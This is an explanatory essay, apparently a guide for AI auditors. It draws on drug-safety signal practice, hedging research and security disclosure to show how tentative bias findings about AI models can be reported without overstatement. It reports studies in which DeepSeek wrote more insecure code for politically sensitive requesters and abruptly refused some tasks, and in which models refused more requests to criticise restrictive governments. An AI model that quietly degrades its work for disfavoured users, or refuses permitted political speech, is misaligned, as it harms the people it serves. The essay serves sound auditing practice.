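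Under the CIOMS definition, a statistic alone is not a signal. When software finds that reports of some event are unusually common for a drug, specialists call the result a "signal of disproportionate reporting". Fusaroli and colleagues want researchers to present it as a suspicion that the drug caused the event only after comparing it with other evidence and, where possible, reading the individual reports. The equivalent for the group that tested M would be to read the 116 pairs before telling anyone about them.

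The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) sets out the stages below. The agency's Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) is responsible for the later ones. The right-hand column gives a possible version of each stage for the finding about religion F.

| Stage | In the European Union | For the finding about F |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Staff search reports, studies and other data | The group finds 116 weaker answers in 200 pairs |
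| Validation | The organization that found the signal checks whether the evidence justifies further analysis | The group reads the answers and checks the judge |
| Confirmation | A designated country or PRAC member decides within 30 days whether PRAC should take it up | A second team decides whether it deserves a full study |
| Prioritization | PRAC weighs the possible effect on patients and sets a timetable | The teams ask how many people M could affect, and how badly |
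| Assessment | PRAC evaluates all the available data, including the company's | They run new pairs and ask the developer for its records |
| Recommendation | PRAC asks for more data, a new label, some other step or nothing | They call for a fix, warn users or close the matter |

Some of these terms would mislead an outsider. A "confirmed" signal is one that PRAC should look at, and the agency stresses that confirmation does not imply a causal relationship. A signal is "refuted" when a causal link cannot be established "at that point in time", which does not show that there is none. If an auditor published a "confirmed signal of bias against F" in this sense, nearly all readers would wrongly think the bias had been established.

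The criteria for validation are easier to borrow. Reviewers ask whether the event is already on the label, whether higher doses produce more of it, whether a mechanism is plausible, and whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug and returned when they resumed it. Doctors can rarely repeat that last test on a patient, but an auditor can remove the mention of F from a prompt and restore it as often as the budget allows. Jiralerspong and Bricken ran something close to a dose test when they strengthened and weakened Qwen's "CCP alignment" feature.

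Companies normally have two months to supply data, PRAC takes two more to assess them, and there may be several rounds. A company that finds a problem too serious to wait must notify the authorities within three working days. The agency asks companies to use this channel only for emergencies, because less urgent reports could overwhelm it.

### Why a reporting ratio is not a risk

The usual statistical method for detection is disproportionality analysis, and one of its simplest measures is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). Suppose a database contains 200 reports about drug D, and 20 of them mention liver failure. It also contains 10,000 reports about all other drugs, and 100 of those mention liver failure. Then:

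PRR = (20/200) / (100/10,000) = 10% / 1% = 10

Researchers commonly flag a drug if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports of the event, and chi-square is at least 4. *Cardiovascular Safety Landscape of ADT in Prostate Cancer Treatment* uses these thresholds, for example. Chi-square measures how far the counts differ from what chance would produce. A value of 4 corresponds to a z of 2, or roughly the 5% level. Drug D passes easily, with a chi-square of about 137, but a drug with only 90 reports, three of which mentioned liver failure, would also pass. Anyone who screens thousands of drug-event combinations this way will flag many by chance, as CrowdStrike could have with its 120 comparisons.

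A ratio of 10 does not mean that D makes liver failure ten times as likely. The database has no record of how many people took D. Twenty cases would be 1 in 1,000 if 20,000 people took it and 1 in 100,000 if 2 million did, but the ratio would be 10 either way. Doctors and patients also report only some cases, and news coverage can prompt them to report more. The ratio also depends on how many other side effects are reported. If D's users sent in 800 more reports of nausea, liver failure would make up 20 of 1,000 reports and the ratio would drop to 2.

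Screenshots of chatbots have much the same weakness. Users chose what to ask Grok about Musk and which answers to post, and nobody counted the ordinary answers. Paired prompts are better evidence because the auditor knows how many requests the model received, but they don't measure the risk to users. CrowdStrike's 27.2% is a rate among coding requests for an industrial control system based in Tibet, and very few people will send such a request. To estimate how many people a bias affects, an auditor needs to know how often real requests contain the trigger, and usually only the developer or the host can know that.

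### What the agencies publish

A 2007 law requires the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to post a quarterly list of potential signals from its database of reports. Each signal is listed with the product names in the quarter when staff first identify it, according to the FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The FDA says that a listing does not mean it has concluded that the product has the risk, and that it is not suggesting that patients stop taking the drug during the evaluation.

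Each entry has a status, and each list gives the date when the statuses were current. The FDA's list for January to March 2026 has two entries for Beyfortus, an antibody injection that protects infants against a respiratory virus. The entry for a disorder in which the immune system destroys blood platelets has the status "FDA is evaluating the need for regulatory action". For seizures, the FDA had decided no action was needed "at the time based on available information", which ended the evaluation without declaring the product safe. Of the list's 20 entries, 18 were still under evaluation on 4 June 2026. Some entries remain under evaluation far longer, and the status column of the FDA's list for July to September 2023 is dated March 2026.

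*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (Dhodapkar, Shi and colleagues, 2022) followed the 603 unconfirmed signals that the FDA listed from 2008 to 2019. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them, and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action, nearly always a change to the label. Regulatory action doesn't prove that a signal was right, since a regulator may add a warning to a label because the risk is plausible and the warning is easy to add. In a subset of 57 resolved signals with relevant published research, at least one study corroborated the FDA's action in only 17 cases (30%). The other 40 weren't necessarily mistakes, because much of the literature consisted of case reports, which can't settle such questions. Dhodapkar and colleagues suggest that the FDA either relies on evidence it doesn't publish or needs to evaluate signals more thoroughly.

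The European Medicines Agency waits a little longer to publish. It puts a signal on the public agenda of its safety committee, PRAC, only after a second party has confirmed that the signal deserves attention. The agency publishes PRAC's recommendations within a month of their adoption and keeps a cumulative list of every signal the committee has discussed. If PRAC wants a new warning on the label, the agency publishes the exact wording in every official EU language. Companies that supplied data can comment on the preliminary assessment before PRAC adopts its recommendation, which gives them a form of right to reply.

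Both agencies filter signals heavily before publishing them. The FDA listed a median of 48 signals a year, far fewer than its database could generate if three reports were enough to count as a signal. An auditor who posts every difference with a p-value below 0.05 would follow the agencies in publishing unconfirmed findings but skip the filtering that makes this tolerable.

### A checklist for researchers outside the agencies

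Academic researchers can publish without any such filter, and many do. Regulators have opened their databases to the public, free tools make searching them easy, and anonymous data generally need no formal ethics approval. As a result, the number of published analyses has grown almost exponentially since 2017, according to *The reporting of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2024) by Fusaroli, Salvo and colleagues. They cite reviews that found over 75% of such papers left out information needed to understand or repeat the work, and over 66% over-interpreted their findings. Some claimed causation without addressing bias, and some calculated a risk from the reports alone. Such papers can alarm doctors without good reason, as happened with pancreatitis and the class of drugs that includes Ozempic. Similar conditions exist in AI auditing, where models are cheap to query, tools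 such as Petri are free, and most tests involve no human subjects.

The same researchers helped write the READUS-PV guideline as a remedy. A panel of 34 experts from universities, drug companies and regulators agreed on 32 recommendations for the body of a paper and 12 for its abstract. According to Fusaroli and colleagues, researchers should name the method in the title, give their thresholds, say how many reports they excluded and why, and present all results with confidence intervals. They should disclose financial and intellectual conflicts of interest, including any legal action, and say whether the data and code are available. They should also state that the method alone cannot prove causation or measure how often an event occurs, and say in the abstract that it only generates or refines hypotheses.

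Much of this would apply directly to AI audits. A rule to present all results would have required CrowdStrike to publish the rates for its other configurations. The rule about abstracts would have helped readers of *MIRAGE*, which contains placeholder numbers.

The READUS-PV checklist may not improve the findings themselves. *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) calls its value in reducing false positives "speculative", because nobody had yet tested it on real studies. Researchers have begun to use it. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide* (2026), for example, includes completed checklists and the analysis code, which lets others find mistakes. But a team can complete the whole checklist and still be wrong, and Fusaroli and colleagues themselves warn against using READUS-PV to judge whether a signal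 is true.

### What early and late warnings have cost

In October 1995 Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that third-generation contraceptive pills carried about twice the blood-clot risk of older pills. Mansour and Szarewski (1999), in *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'*, report that the warning came out before the studies behind it were published. Many doctors heard about it from the media before the official letter reached them.

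"Twice the risk" is a relative risk. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Just a Numbers Game?*, the absolute risk rose from 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. About 7,000 women would therefore have had to switch pills to prevent one clot. Women who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant faced a higher risk of clots than they would have on either type of pill.

The Guttmacher Institute reports that third-generation pills fell from 63% of British pill use to 18% after the warnings. The evidence supported switching to another pill, but The Independent described an official study suggesting that one in twenty pill users may have stopped taking the pill because of the warnings.

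Abortions in England and Wales rose from 163,600 in 1995 to 177,500 in 1996, after five years of falling rates (BBC, 1999). The Association for Psychological Science gives an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions due to the scare, nearly the whole increase. The timing makes a large effect likely, but the BBC noted that not everyone accepted this explanation. *Abortion Statistics, England and Wales* (Department of Health, 2010) shows that the rate stayed below 15 per 1,000 women until 1995, reached 17.2 in 1998 and was still 17.5 in 2009. A brief scare can't easily explain a rise that lasted 14 years, so something else was probably pushing the rate up as well.

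The signal about third-generation pills was probably real. *Estimate of Venous Thromboembolism and Related-Deaths* (2014) reports that studies since 1995 have shown a higher risk with these pills. However, *A Tale as Old as Time* (2026) recounts that by the end of 1998 three major studies without industry sponsorship had found the higher risk, while three sponsored ones had not. The British regulator later lowered its estimate from 2 times the risk to 1.7 times. The harm came mainly because the finding was roughly correct but few women understood its size. The group that tested M could make the same mistake if it wrote, truthfully, that members of F got the weaker answer 38% more often than members of the other faith (116 pairs against 84). Many readers would imagine a much larger gap than 58 pairs against 42 in every 100.

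Waiting can do far more harm. In a large trial reported in November 2000, heart attacks were about four times as common among patients taking Merck's painkiller Vioxx as among those taking an older drug, naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial couldn't rule this out because it had no placebo group. An audit that calls one AI model unusual relative to a few others can be disputed in the same way. The FDA added the heart findings to the label in 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial against placebo found about twice the risk of heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues later estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 additional cases of serious heart disease in the United States. That estimate covers all the years Vioxx was sold, not just those after the 2000 report, but a clear public warning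 in 2000 would probably have prevented many of these cases.

Fear of causing a scare can delay a warning. In the 1960s the British researcher Isabel Gal suspected that hormone pregnancy tests such as Primodos caused birth defects. According to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, the drug-safety official William Inman privately agreed that the tests were "not essential". But he doubted Gal's methods and worried that publicity would frighten women off the contraceptive pill, which had a similar composition, and he recalled being advised not to discuss the matter. Whether the tests harmed anyone remains disputed. His fear had some basis, given what happened in 1995, but women would have lost almost nothing by using a different pregnancy test. A warning that said so, and explained why it did not apply to the pill, would have dealt with the risk of panic better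 than silence did.

Acetaminophen (paracetamol, the drug in Tylenol) shows what can go wrong when officials overstate an early warning. On 22 September 2025 President Trump told pregnant women to avoid the drug, citing a link with autism. The FDA began to change the label, but told doctors the same day that nobody had established a causal relationship and that some studies had contrary findings. Within days the European and British regulators and the World Health Organization replied that the evidence did not show that acetaminophen causes autism. A 2024 study of about 2.5 million Swedish children had found a slight association, which disappeared when the researchers compared siblings. Reviews in the *BMJ* in November 2025 and in a *Lancet* journal in January 2026 found no convincing evidence of causation either. Fever during pregnancy has its own risks, so women who followed the advice may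 have gone without the standard treatment for no benefit.

The FDA never put the claim about acetaminophen and autism on its list of signals. The list for April to June 2025 includes acetaminophen, but for severe allergic reactions, and the list for July to September 2025, the quarter of the announcement, does not mention the drug. The likely reason is that the lists cover only signals that rest at least partly on the agency's database, while the evidence on autism came from population studies. The claim therefore has no entry with a status and a date, and the FDA has no entry to close if the evidence keeps going against it.

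### How far the comparison holds for AI

The agencies can publish signals early because someone is obliged to follow them up. Dhodapkar and colleagues found that 93% of FDA signals at least three years old had been resolved. European companies must by law give PRAC the data it requests. By contrast, the attempt to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding depended on two researchers who happened to take an interest. No regulator could require CrowdStrike to hand over its pooled rates, or DeepSeek to explain its training.

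AI auditing also lacks a shared database. Anyone who wants to know whether Chinese models write worse code for disfavored customers has to find CrowdStrike's report, the failed attempts to reproduce it, Booz Allen's appendix and Hirundo's case study, then work out that they tested different models and used different measures. A database could list all four in one entry and state which of them concern DeepSeek-R1. Auditors have no agreed vocabulary either, so one company's "finding" may rest on far less evidence than another's "preliminary observation".

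Auditors can often confirm a finding much faster than drug regulators can, which weakens their case for publishing early. A rare side effect may take years to confirm, and nobody can speed this up by deliberately giving the drug to more patients. The group that tested M could run its 780 new pairs in a day or two. Unless people are in immediate danger, an auditor who could have a much better answer next week has little excuse for publishing a weak one now. But some auditors can't run the decisive test, for instance because it requires the developer's records. Their position is closer to a drug regulator's, and publishing may be the only way to get the evidence.

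Models also change faster than drugs. A developer could replace a model before a four-month assessment finished, and an entry that stayed open for years would be useless to the people it was meant to warn. But European practice offers a way to handle the many versions of a model. Reviewers have to decide whether a signal applies to every product with the same active substance or only to one formulation. Model weights are like the active substance, and a deployment, with its system prompt and filters, is like one manufacturer's tablet. DeepSeek's website and the copy of DeepSeek-R1 on AWS would therefore need separate entries until someone showed that both had the problem.

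The comparison is weakest when it comes to who a listing can harm. An entry about Beyfortus and seizures casts suspicion on a product. An entry about M and religion F does too, but it may add to the stigma that members of F already face. An entry about a favored politician or company also casts doubt on that politician or company. The agencies' standard disclaimer covers only the product.

### What an auditor could adopt alone

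A status label with a date needs no institution. The group that tested M could publish an entry like this one:

> The 3 March version of Model M, on the developer's own website, may give weaker career advice to members of religion F. As of 10 June, this suspected problem is under test, with one wording and one judge so far. The next update is due by 10 July.

The labels should be ordinary phrases, because "confirmed" and "refuted" are so misleading in the European system. "Under test", "repeated by another team", "not found again" and "closed without a conclusion" would cover most cases. The auditor should decide in advance what moves an entry from one label to another. A single small test that finds nothing shouldn't be enough for "not found again", because small tests often miss real effects.

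The FDA also promises updates, and keeps each entry on its page until it has taken action or decided that none is needed. An auditor could do the same, and keep signals that testing did not confirm as visible as the rest, so that readers can see how often its suspicions fail. This takes courage, particularly for a company that sells audits. A small research group may also run out of money or move on to other work, leaving "under test" beside a company's name for years. A fixed expiry date would help, with the label changing automatically to "not followed up" if the group posts nothing by 10 July.

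An auditing group can also partly copy the separation between validation and confirmation. In Europe, when a company reports a signal, someone outside the company decides whether PRAC should take it up. The group could give its prompts and the model's answers to another laboratory and ask only whether the result deserves a full study. That check might take a day's work. The group can't give itself the power to demand a developer's records. It can't create a shared database alone either, but it can publish entries in a form that others could later combine.

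These measures help only people who visit the auditor's page. Most readers will see the finding in a headline or a post, without the label or the date, so the sentence that states the finding also has to state its limits.

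## Wording a finding so that its limits survive

A hedge is wording that limits the strength of a claim. "Probably" limits how likely the claim is, "in one test of 200 pairs" limits how widely it applies, and "we did not test why" keeps readers from assuming a cause. "May" on its own limits very little, because anything that isn't impossible may be true. The group that tested M needs hedges that show readers how much to believe and that other people will keep when they retell the finding.

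### Probability and confidence

Probability is how likely a claim is to be true, and confidence is how good the evidence behind that probability is. Under the assumptions of the earlier Bayes' rule example, there is a 46% chance that M's bias against F is real. More study of a fair coin won't change its 50% chance of landing heads, but one more test of M would change the 46% a lot. If the test has 80% power, a positive result would raise the chance to 93%, and a negative one would lower it to 15%. The group should therefore say that the odds are about even and that its confidence is low.

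Two large institutions have written rules for expressing both. US intelligence agencies follow a directive known as ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015); ODNI is the office that oversees them. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, used the scale that Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. Both attach fixed probabilities to ordinary words, but not the same ones:

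| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (IPCC: virtually certain) | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (IPCC: about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |
| Almost no chance (IPCC: exceptionally unlikely) | 1–5% | 0–1% |

Intelligence analysts call a 60% chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". Since even professionals with written scales disagree, an auditor can't expect the public to know what "likely" means and should give the number. Mastrandrea and colleagues also prefer a numerical range where the evidence supports one, and they warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". An auditor who has no idea whether a finding is true should say so instead of giving it a 50% chance.

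The IPCC rates confidence on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far it agrees. ODNI bases confidence on the reasoning and evidence behind a judgment and on how well the analyst understands the topic. It forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence.

That rule exists because senior officials had found such sentences confusing, according to a 2024 paper from the National Intelligence University, which trains US intelligence staff. The paper gives an example of a nonsensical pairing: Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade Freedonia tomorrow, and "we have low confidence in this judgment". Likelihood and confidence are separate measures, but they aren't independent, because poor evidence can't justify near certainty. Other problems the paper describes are that agencies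 defined the confidence levels differently and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default.

An auditor probably shouldn't use confidence labels, because many readers would take "low confidence" to mean that the finding is probably false. Writing "We used one wording and one judge" instead lets readers see why the evidence is weak and decide how much that matters.

### What makes a hedge useful

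Many papers use a hedge like "These preliminary results suggest that M may be biased against F and should be interpreted with caution." Readers can't tell whether the problem is a small sample, a doubtful judge or something else. A more useful version would be "We used one wording and one judge. We will withdraw this finding if 780 new pairs do not repeat it." Readers then know what the researchers have not shown and what would change their conclusion. ODNI likewise tells analysts to identify indicators that would alter their judgments.

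Sometimes a single verb can preserve a finding's limits. Potash (2026), in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, had six models play a guessing game that required them to read up to 1,024 Wikipedia paragraphs at once. Two Chinese providers, Moonshot and Z.ai, rejected the longest prompts without saying which paragraph was the problem. Potash repeatedly halved the set and resubmitted it, and in 105 requests found three paragraphs that triggered Moonshot's rejections. They were about a class of Taiwanese frigates, the purged Chinese intellectual Luo Longji, and Simon Cheng, a Hong Kong activist whom the Chinese authorities detained in 2019. On Z.ai, the search ended when removing the paragraph about Cheng made the prompt pass.

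Potash wrote that the documents were "identified on" a provider, not "blocked by" it. "Blocked by Moonshot" beside the first two would have implied that Z.ai accepted them, and he had not tested that. (If both were still in the prompt that passed, the pass would itself be some evidence that Z.ai accepts them, so the contents of that prompt matter.)

Potash was just as careful about the cause. The paragraph on Cheng mentioned a charge of soliciting prostitutes, which Cheng denies, so a filter for sexual content might have caught it. When Potash deleted the sentence containing the charge, Z.ai accepted the paragraph, but that sentence also described Cheng's detention by the Chinese authorities. Potash said that the test showed which sentence was responsible, but not whether the filter had reacted to sex or politics.

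Yet he writes in his abstract that Moonshot "rejected" three paragraphs and that "Z.ai rejected the third of these". Someone who reads only the abstract will conclude that Z.ai accepted the other two. He had chosen his verb in the body of the paper to avoid that implication.

### From "seems unlikely" to "may intentionally"

Hedges are less likely to survive when other people retell the finding. CrowdStrike wrote that deliberate training to produce insecure code "seems unlikely". Six days later the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a research institute in Washington, published a brief on the study titled *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025). The title includes the hedge "may", but applies it to the explanation that CrowdStrike had called unlikely. It also changes "insecure" code to "malicious" code. The brief mentioned neither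 CrowdStrike's assessment nor its own guess that the insecure code was an accidental side effect of training.

FDD's brief said researchers had discovered that DeepSeek added the vulnerabilities only after it had finished reasoning, and took this as a sign of bias rather than poor training data. CrowdStrike had not reported this, and had described a last-minute change only in DeepSeek's refusals to write code for Falun Gong. The brief's recommendation that Congress work to ban Chinese models from critical infrastructure and government devices rested partly on this misreading, though there may be good arguments for such a ban.

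CrowdStrike's own wording made some of the exaggeration easy. Its post opened by claiming that sensitive topics raise the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities "by up to 50%", but the only increase for which it gave both figures, from 19% to 27.2%, is 43%. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers* then dropped "up to" and presented a rise in the share of flawed responses as a rise in the number of bugs. CrowdStrike also called the last-minute refusals an "intrinsic kill switch", which most people understand as something a manufacturer builds in on purpose, and Technology Decisions used the term in its headline, *CrowdStrike says it found a killswitch in DeepSeek*.

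CrowdStrike's post gives the 50% figure in the second paragraph, but discusses doubts about intent only after all the results. The reminder that the trigger words don't produce insecure code every time comes in the conclusion. Anyone who stopped before the end of the results would have seen the figure without either caveat.

### One study under several headlines

On 16 July 2026, ABC News and Euronews both published stories about *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the independent body that rules on disputed posts on Meta's platforms. Their headlines seem to describe different findings. ABC News ran an Associated Press story as *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), while Euronews titled its story *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026).

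The Oversight Board had asked ten models from six companies to write protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, all of which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. They refused 14% of the requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Refusal rates varied widely by model. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests in either group, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% in the first and 16% in the second. The Board said it could not determine the cause and had tested the underlying models, not the chatbot apps that people use. Both headlines nevertheless have "chatbots" as their subject.

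"At risk of" in the ABC headline preserves some doubt about the consequences, but the summary below it describes major models as "likely to refuse to criticize restrictive leaders". The models complied about two-thirds of the time. The Associated Press reporter had correctly written "more likely to refuse", and dropping "more" turned a true comparison into a false statement about how models usually behave.

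Euronews called the freer group of places "Western leaders", although Japan and Taiwan are not Western. For social media it shortened the headline to "AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats". That describes an attitude, but the flyer and limerick requests tested whether models would write criticism when asked. The Board had also asked the models for opinions, with mixed results. Those that answered were more likely to recommend supporting the governments in the freer group, which does not suggest hostility towards them. They were also more likely to say there were no good reasons to join protests against the restrictive governments, often because protesting there is dangerous.

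Fortune ran the same Associated Press text as ABC, including the statement that the cause was unknown, but gave it the strongest headline, Tang's *AI chatbots may be the most perfect propaganda machine ever invented* (2026). The article's caution about the cause did not prevent a careless headline, in which "may" was again the only sign of doubt.

AI-generated summaries can drop hedges too. The Board had written that restrictions of this kind "could constitute censorship-by-proxy", but OECD's *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, described the bias as "violating freedom of expression". Suzor, a Board member who helped to lead the research, also used stronger wording in *An Export We Don't Want*, calling it "the clear implication" that the models are somehow reflecting the speech restrictions of repressive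 countries.

The Board could have offered journalists a sentence like "Ten AI models refused 34% of requests to criticize governments that punish criticism, and 14% of requests about other governments, for reasons we don't know." It is accurate, short enough to quote in full, and more informative than any of the headlines.

### What press-release research found

Overstatements in health press releases often reappear in the news. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers they described and with 668 news stories that followed. In 40% of the press releases, the advice to readers went further than the paper's, and a third of the press releases about correlations presented them as causes. When a press release overstated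 a causal claim, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it did not.

Much of the exaggeration that people blame on journalists was therefore already in press releases from the scientists' own universities. Exaggerated press releases did not clearly attract more coverage. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) found the same link between press releases and news in a new sample from 2014 and 2015. Scientific journals exaggerate somewhat less than universities in their press releases. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* reports exaggeration rates of 23% for advice and 21% for causal claims in the journal press releases studied in *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016).

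These studies could not show that better press releases cause better news, because some topics may invite exaggeration from everyone who writes about them. A drop in exaggeration after criticism also does not prove that the criticism worked. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the rate of causal overstatement in press releases fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study had received wide publicity. But the samples were small enough that chance could explain the drop, and any improvement in the news itself was not statistically significant.

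Adams and colleagues (2019) ran a randomized trial, *Claims of causality in health news*, with 312 press releases from nine press offices. They left one group of releases unchanged, matched the headlines and main claims to the strength of the evidence in a second, added explicit statements about causation to a third, and made both changes in a fourth. They then examined 2,257 news stories. Their headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time for press releases assigned to have matched claims, and 52% of the time for the others.

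That is a small gain, partly because the press offices did not always use the assigned wording and had started to write more cautiously anyway. When the researchers grouped press releases by their actual wording instead, the gap was much larger, 60% against 32%, although this comparison is not randomised. The cautious press releases got about as much coverage as the others. An explicit caveat appeared in 20% of news stories when the press release had one and in almost none when it didn't. Because most stories left out even a caveat that the press release included, an auditor should put the most important limit inside the claim, where a journalist has to rewrite the sentence to remove it.

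Auditors may also worry that the public will trust them less if they admit doubt. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question with 5,780 people, including one experiment on the BBC News website. Some participants saw a figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others saw it with a statement that the true figure might be higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is another reason to write "about 45%" rather than "may". But the figures were statistics on subjects like unemployment, and readers may react differently to an uncertain claim about a politician they feel strongly about.

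### A finding about a politician at three levels of confidence

Suppose an auditor sends M pairs of requests to summarize the same speech, one attributing it to Senator Vale, an invented politician, and the other to a colleague from her party. A model judge rates the summary under Vale's name less favorable in 117 of 200 pairs. The auditor then runs 800 new pairs, using ten wordings of the request and a second judge that does not see the names, and Vale gets the less favorable summary in 456. Later, a team at another university writes its own prompts and finds the same in 452 of 800 pairs.

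The auditor could report the finding like this at each stage:

| | Low: one test | Moderate: two tests by one group | High: repeated by another team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | In a first small test, Model M summarized speeches less favorably under Senator Vale's name | Two tests by one group find Model M less favorable to speeches under Senator Vale's name | Model M summarizes speeches less favorably under Senator Vale's name, two teams find |
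| Abstract | Model M summarized the same speech less favorably under Senator Vale's name than under a colleague's in 117 of 200 pairs. We used one wording and one judge. We put the chance that M does this reliably at about 45%. We did not test why the summaries differed. We will withdraw this finding if 800 new pairs do not repeat it. | In 800 new pairs with ten wordings, Vale's name got the less favorable summary 57% of the time. The judge did not see the names. We put the chance that M does this reliably at about 90%. Nobody outside our group has repeated the test, and we do not know the cause. | Model M summarizes the same speech less favorably under Senator Vale's name in about 57 of every 100 pairs. A second team found this with its own prompts. We put the chance that M does this reliably at about 97%. Neither team tested why, or whether other models do the same. |
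| Post | Model M gave Senator Vale the less favorable summary in 117 of 200 pairs. This is one small test, with about even odds of holding up. Cause unknown. New results by 10 July. | A second test agrees: Model M gave Senator Vale the less favorable summary in 57 of every 100 pairs. Very likely real, but no other team has checked. Cause unknown. | Two teams now find that Model M summarizes speeches less favorably under Senator Vale's name, in about 57 of every 100 pairs. Neither knows why. |

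The 45% comes from the same assumptions as the calculation for F. The other two percentages are slightly lower than that calculation would give if repeated, because the tests may share a flaw, such as model judges with similar biases.

The verb tense depends on the evidence. "Summarized" describes what M did in one test, while "summarizes" implies that M does it as a rule, so the auditor should save the present tense for a finding that has held up in further tests. None of the versions uses "biased", which would imply that the difference is unfair. Every post includes the size of the difference, because people will share the post as a screenshot without the abstract.

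The phrase "cause unknown" stays in the wording through the final stage, because the two additional tests made it far more likely that the difference is real but gave no evidence of why it exists. By the third stage, the auditor may be tempted to relax this hedge along with the others, and readers will be more inclined than before to believe that someone caused the difference deliberately.

### Hedges as cover for insinuation

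A hedge can also help someone make an accusation without evidence. "M's developer may be working for Senator Vale's opponents" would damage both the developer and the opponents, and the writer could answer any objection by saying it was only a possibility. FDD's title works in much the same way. A word like "suspected" doesn't reliably protect the writer from a defamation claim either.

An auditor should hedge only claims that they have tested. The auditor tested how M summarizes speeches, so "about 45%" appropriately qualifies a claim that has some evidence behind it. Nobody tested whether the developer took orders from Vale's opponents. That claim would still be untested if the auditor added "may", so the auditor should leave it out.

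Denying an allegation that nobody has made can suggest it to readers. "We found no evidence that Senator Vale's opponents paid the developer" would introduce most readers to the idea of a bribe. "We did not test why the summaries differed" is safer because it names no suspect. CrowdStrike had good reason to address the possibility of deliberate sabotage and say that it seemed unlikely, because the Washington Post had raised it two months earlier, but CrowdStrike should have done so nearer the top.

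Another reason to distrust hedges is that an auditor who always writes "may" can never be wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments in order to reduce the risk of being wrong. If an auditor states probabilities, readers can check its record. Of twenty findings published at 45%, about nine should hold up. If only two do, readers have good reason to discount the auditor's next finding.

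Some findings are too weak to publish however well the auditor words them. Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve low-confidence findings for "areas of major concern" and want authors to explain why they are presenting them. The first result about Vale might qualify if she were standing for election in two weeks and voters were using M to compare candidates. With no election near, the auditor could run the other 800 pairs before naming her in public. In the meantime, it could send the full result, including its limits, to the developer, who is better placed than the press to find out what is wrong.

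## Whom to tell first and how long to wait: lessons from security disclosure

Security researchers usually tell the maker of a product about a flaw before they tell anyone else. They call this coordinated disclosure, and most proposals for reporting problems in AI models start from it. It includes a date on which the researcher will publish, whatever the developer has done by then. A private warning to M's developer would have no such date.

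### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain request makes a company's web server reveal its customers' passwords. She privately sends the steps for reproducing the problem to the company, whose engineers confirm the flaw, write a patch and release it. She then publishes the details, so that customers understand why they need the patch and other programmers can avoid the same mistake. If the company ignores her, or if dozens of companies use the faulty code, she can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports on to everyone who has to write a patch.

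The secrecy protects customers, because anyone who hears of the flaw before the patch exists could use it to steal passwords. But it also suits a company that would rather not pay for a patch, and criminals may find the flaw themselves in the meantime. Researchers therefore set deadlines. CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists, although it may move the date for an unusually serious threat or for a fix that requires changing a shared technical standard.

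Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws in Google's and other companies' software, gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw. If the company releases a patch in that time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, to give people time to install it. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes at once, unless the company is nearly finished and asks for up to 14 more days. When attackers are already using a flaw, the team cuts the 90 days to seven, because withholding the details no longer hides the flaw from them.

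Project Zero calculated that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it reported in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Its disclosure deadline probably helped, but there is no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline.

### Announcing a flaw without its details

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial of earlier announcements. About a week after reporting a flaw, it publishes the company, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker. Many companies build other companies' software into their products, and they often learn late that they have a patch to pass on. The early announcement gives them advance notice.

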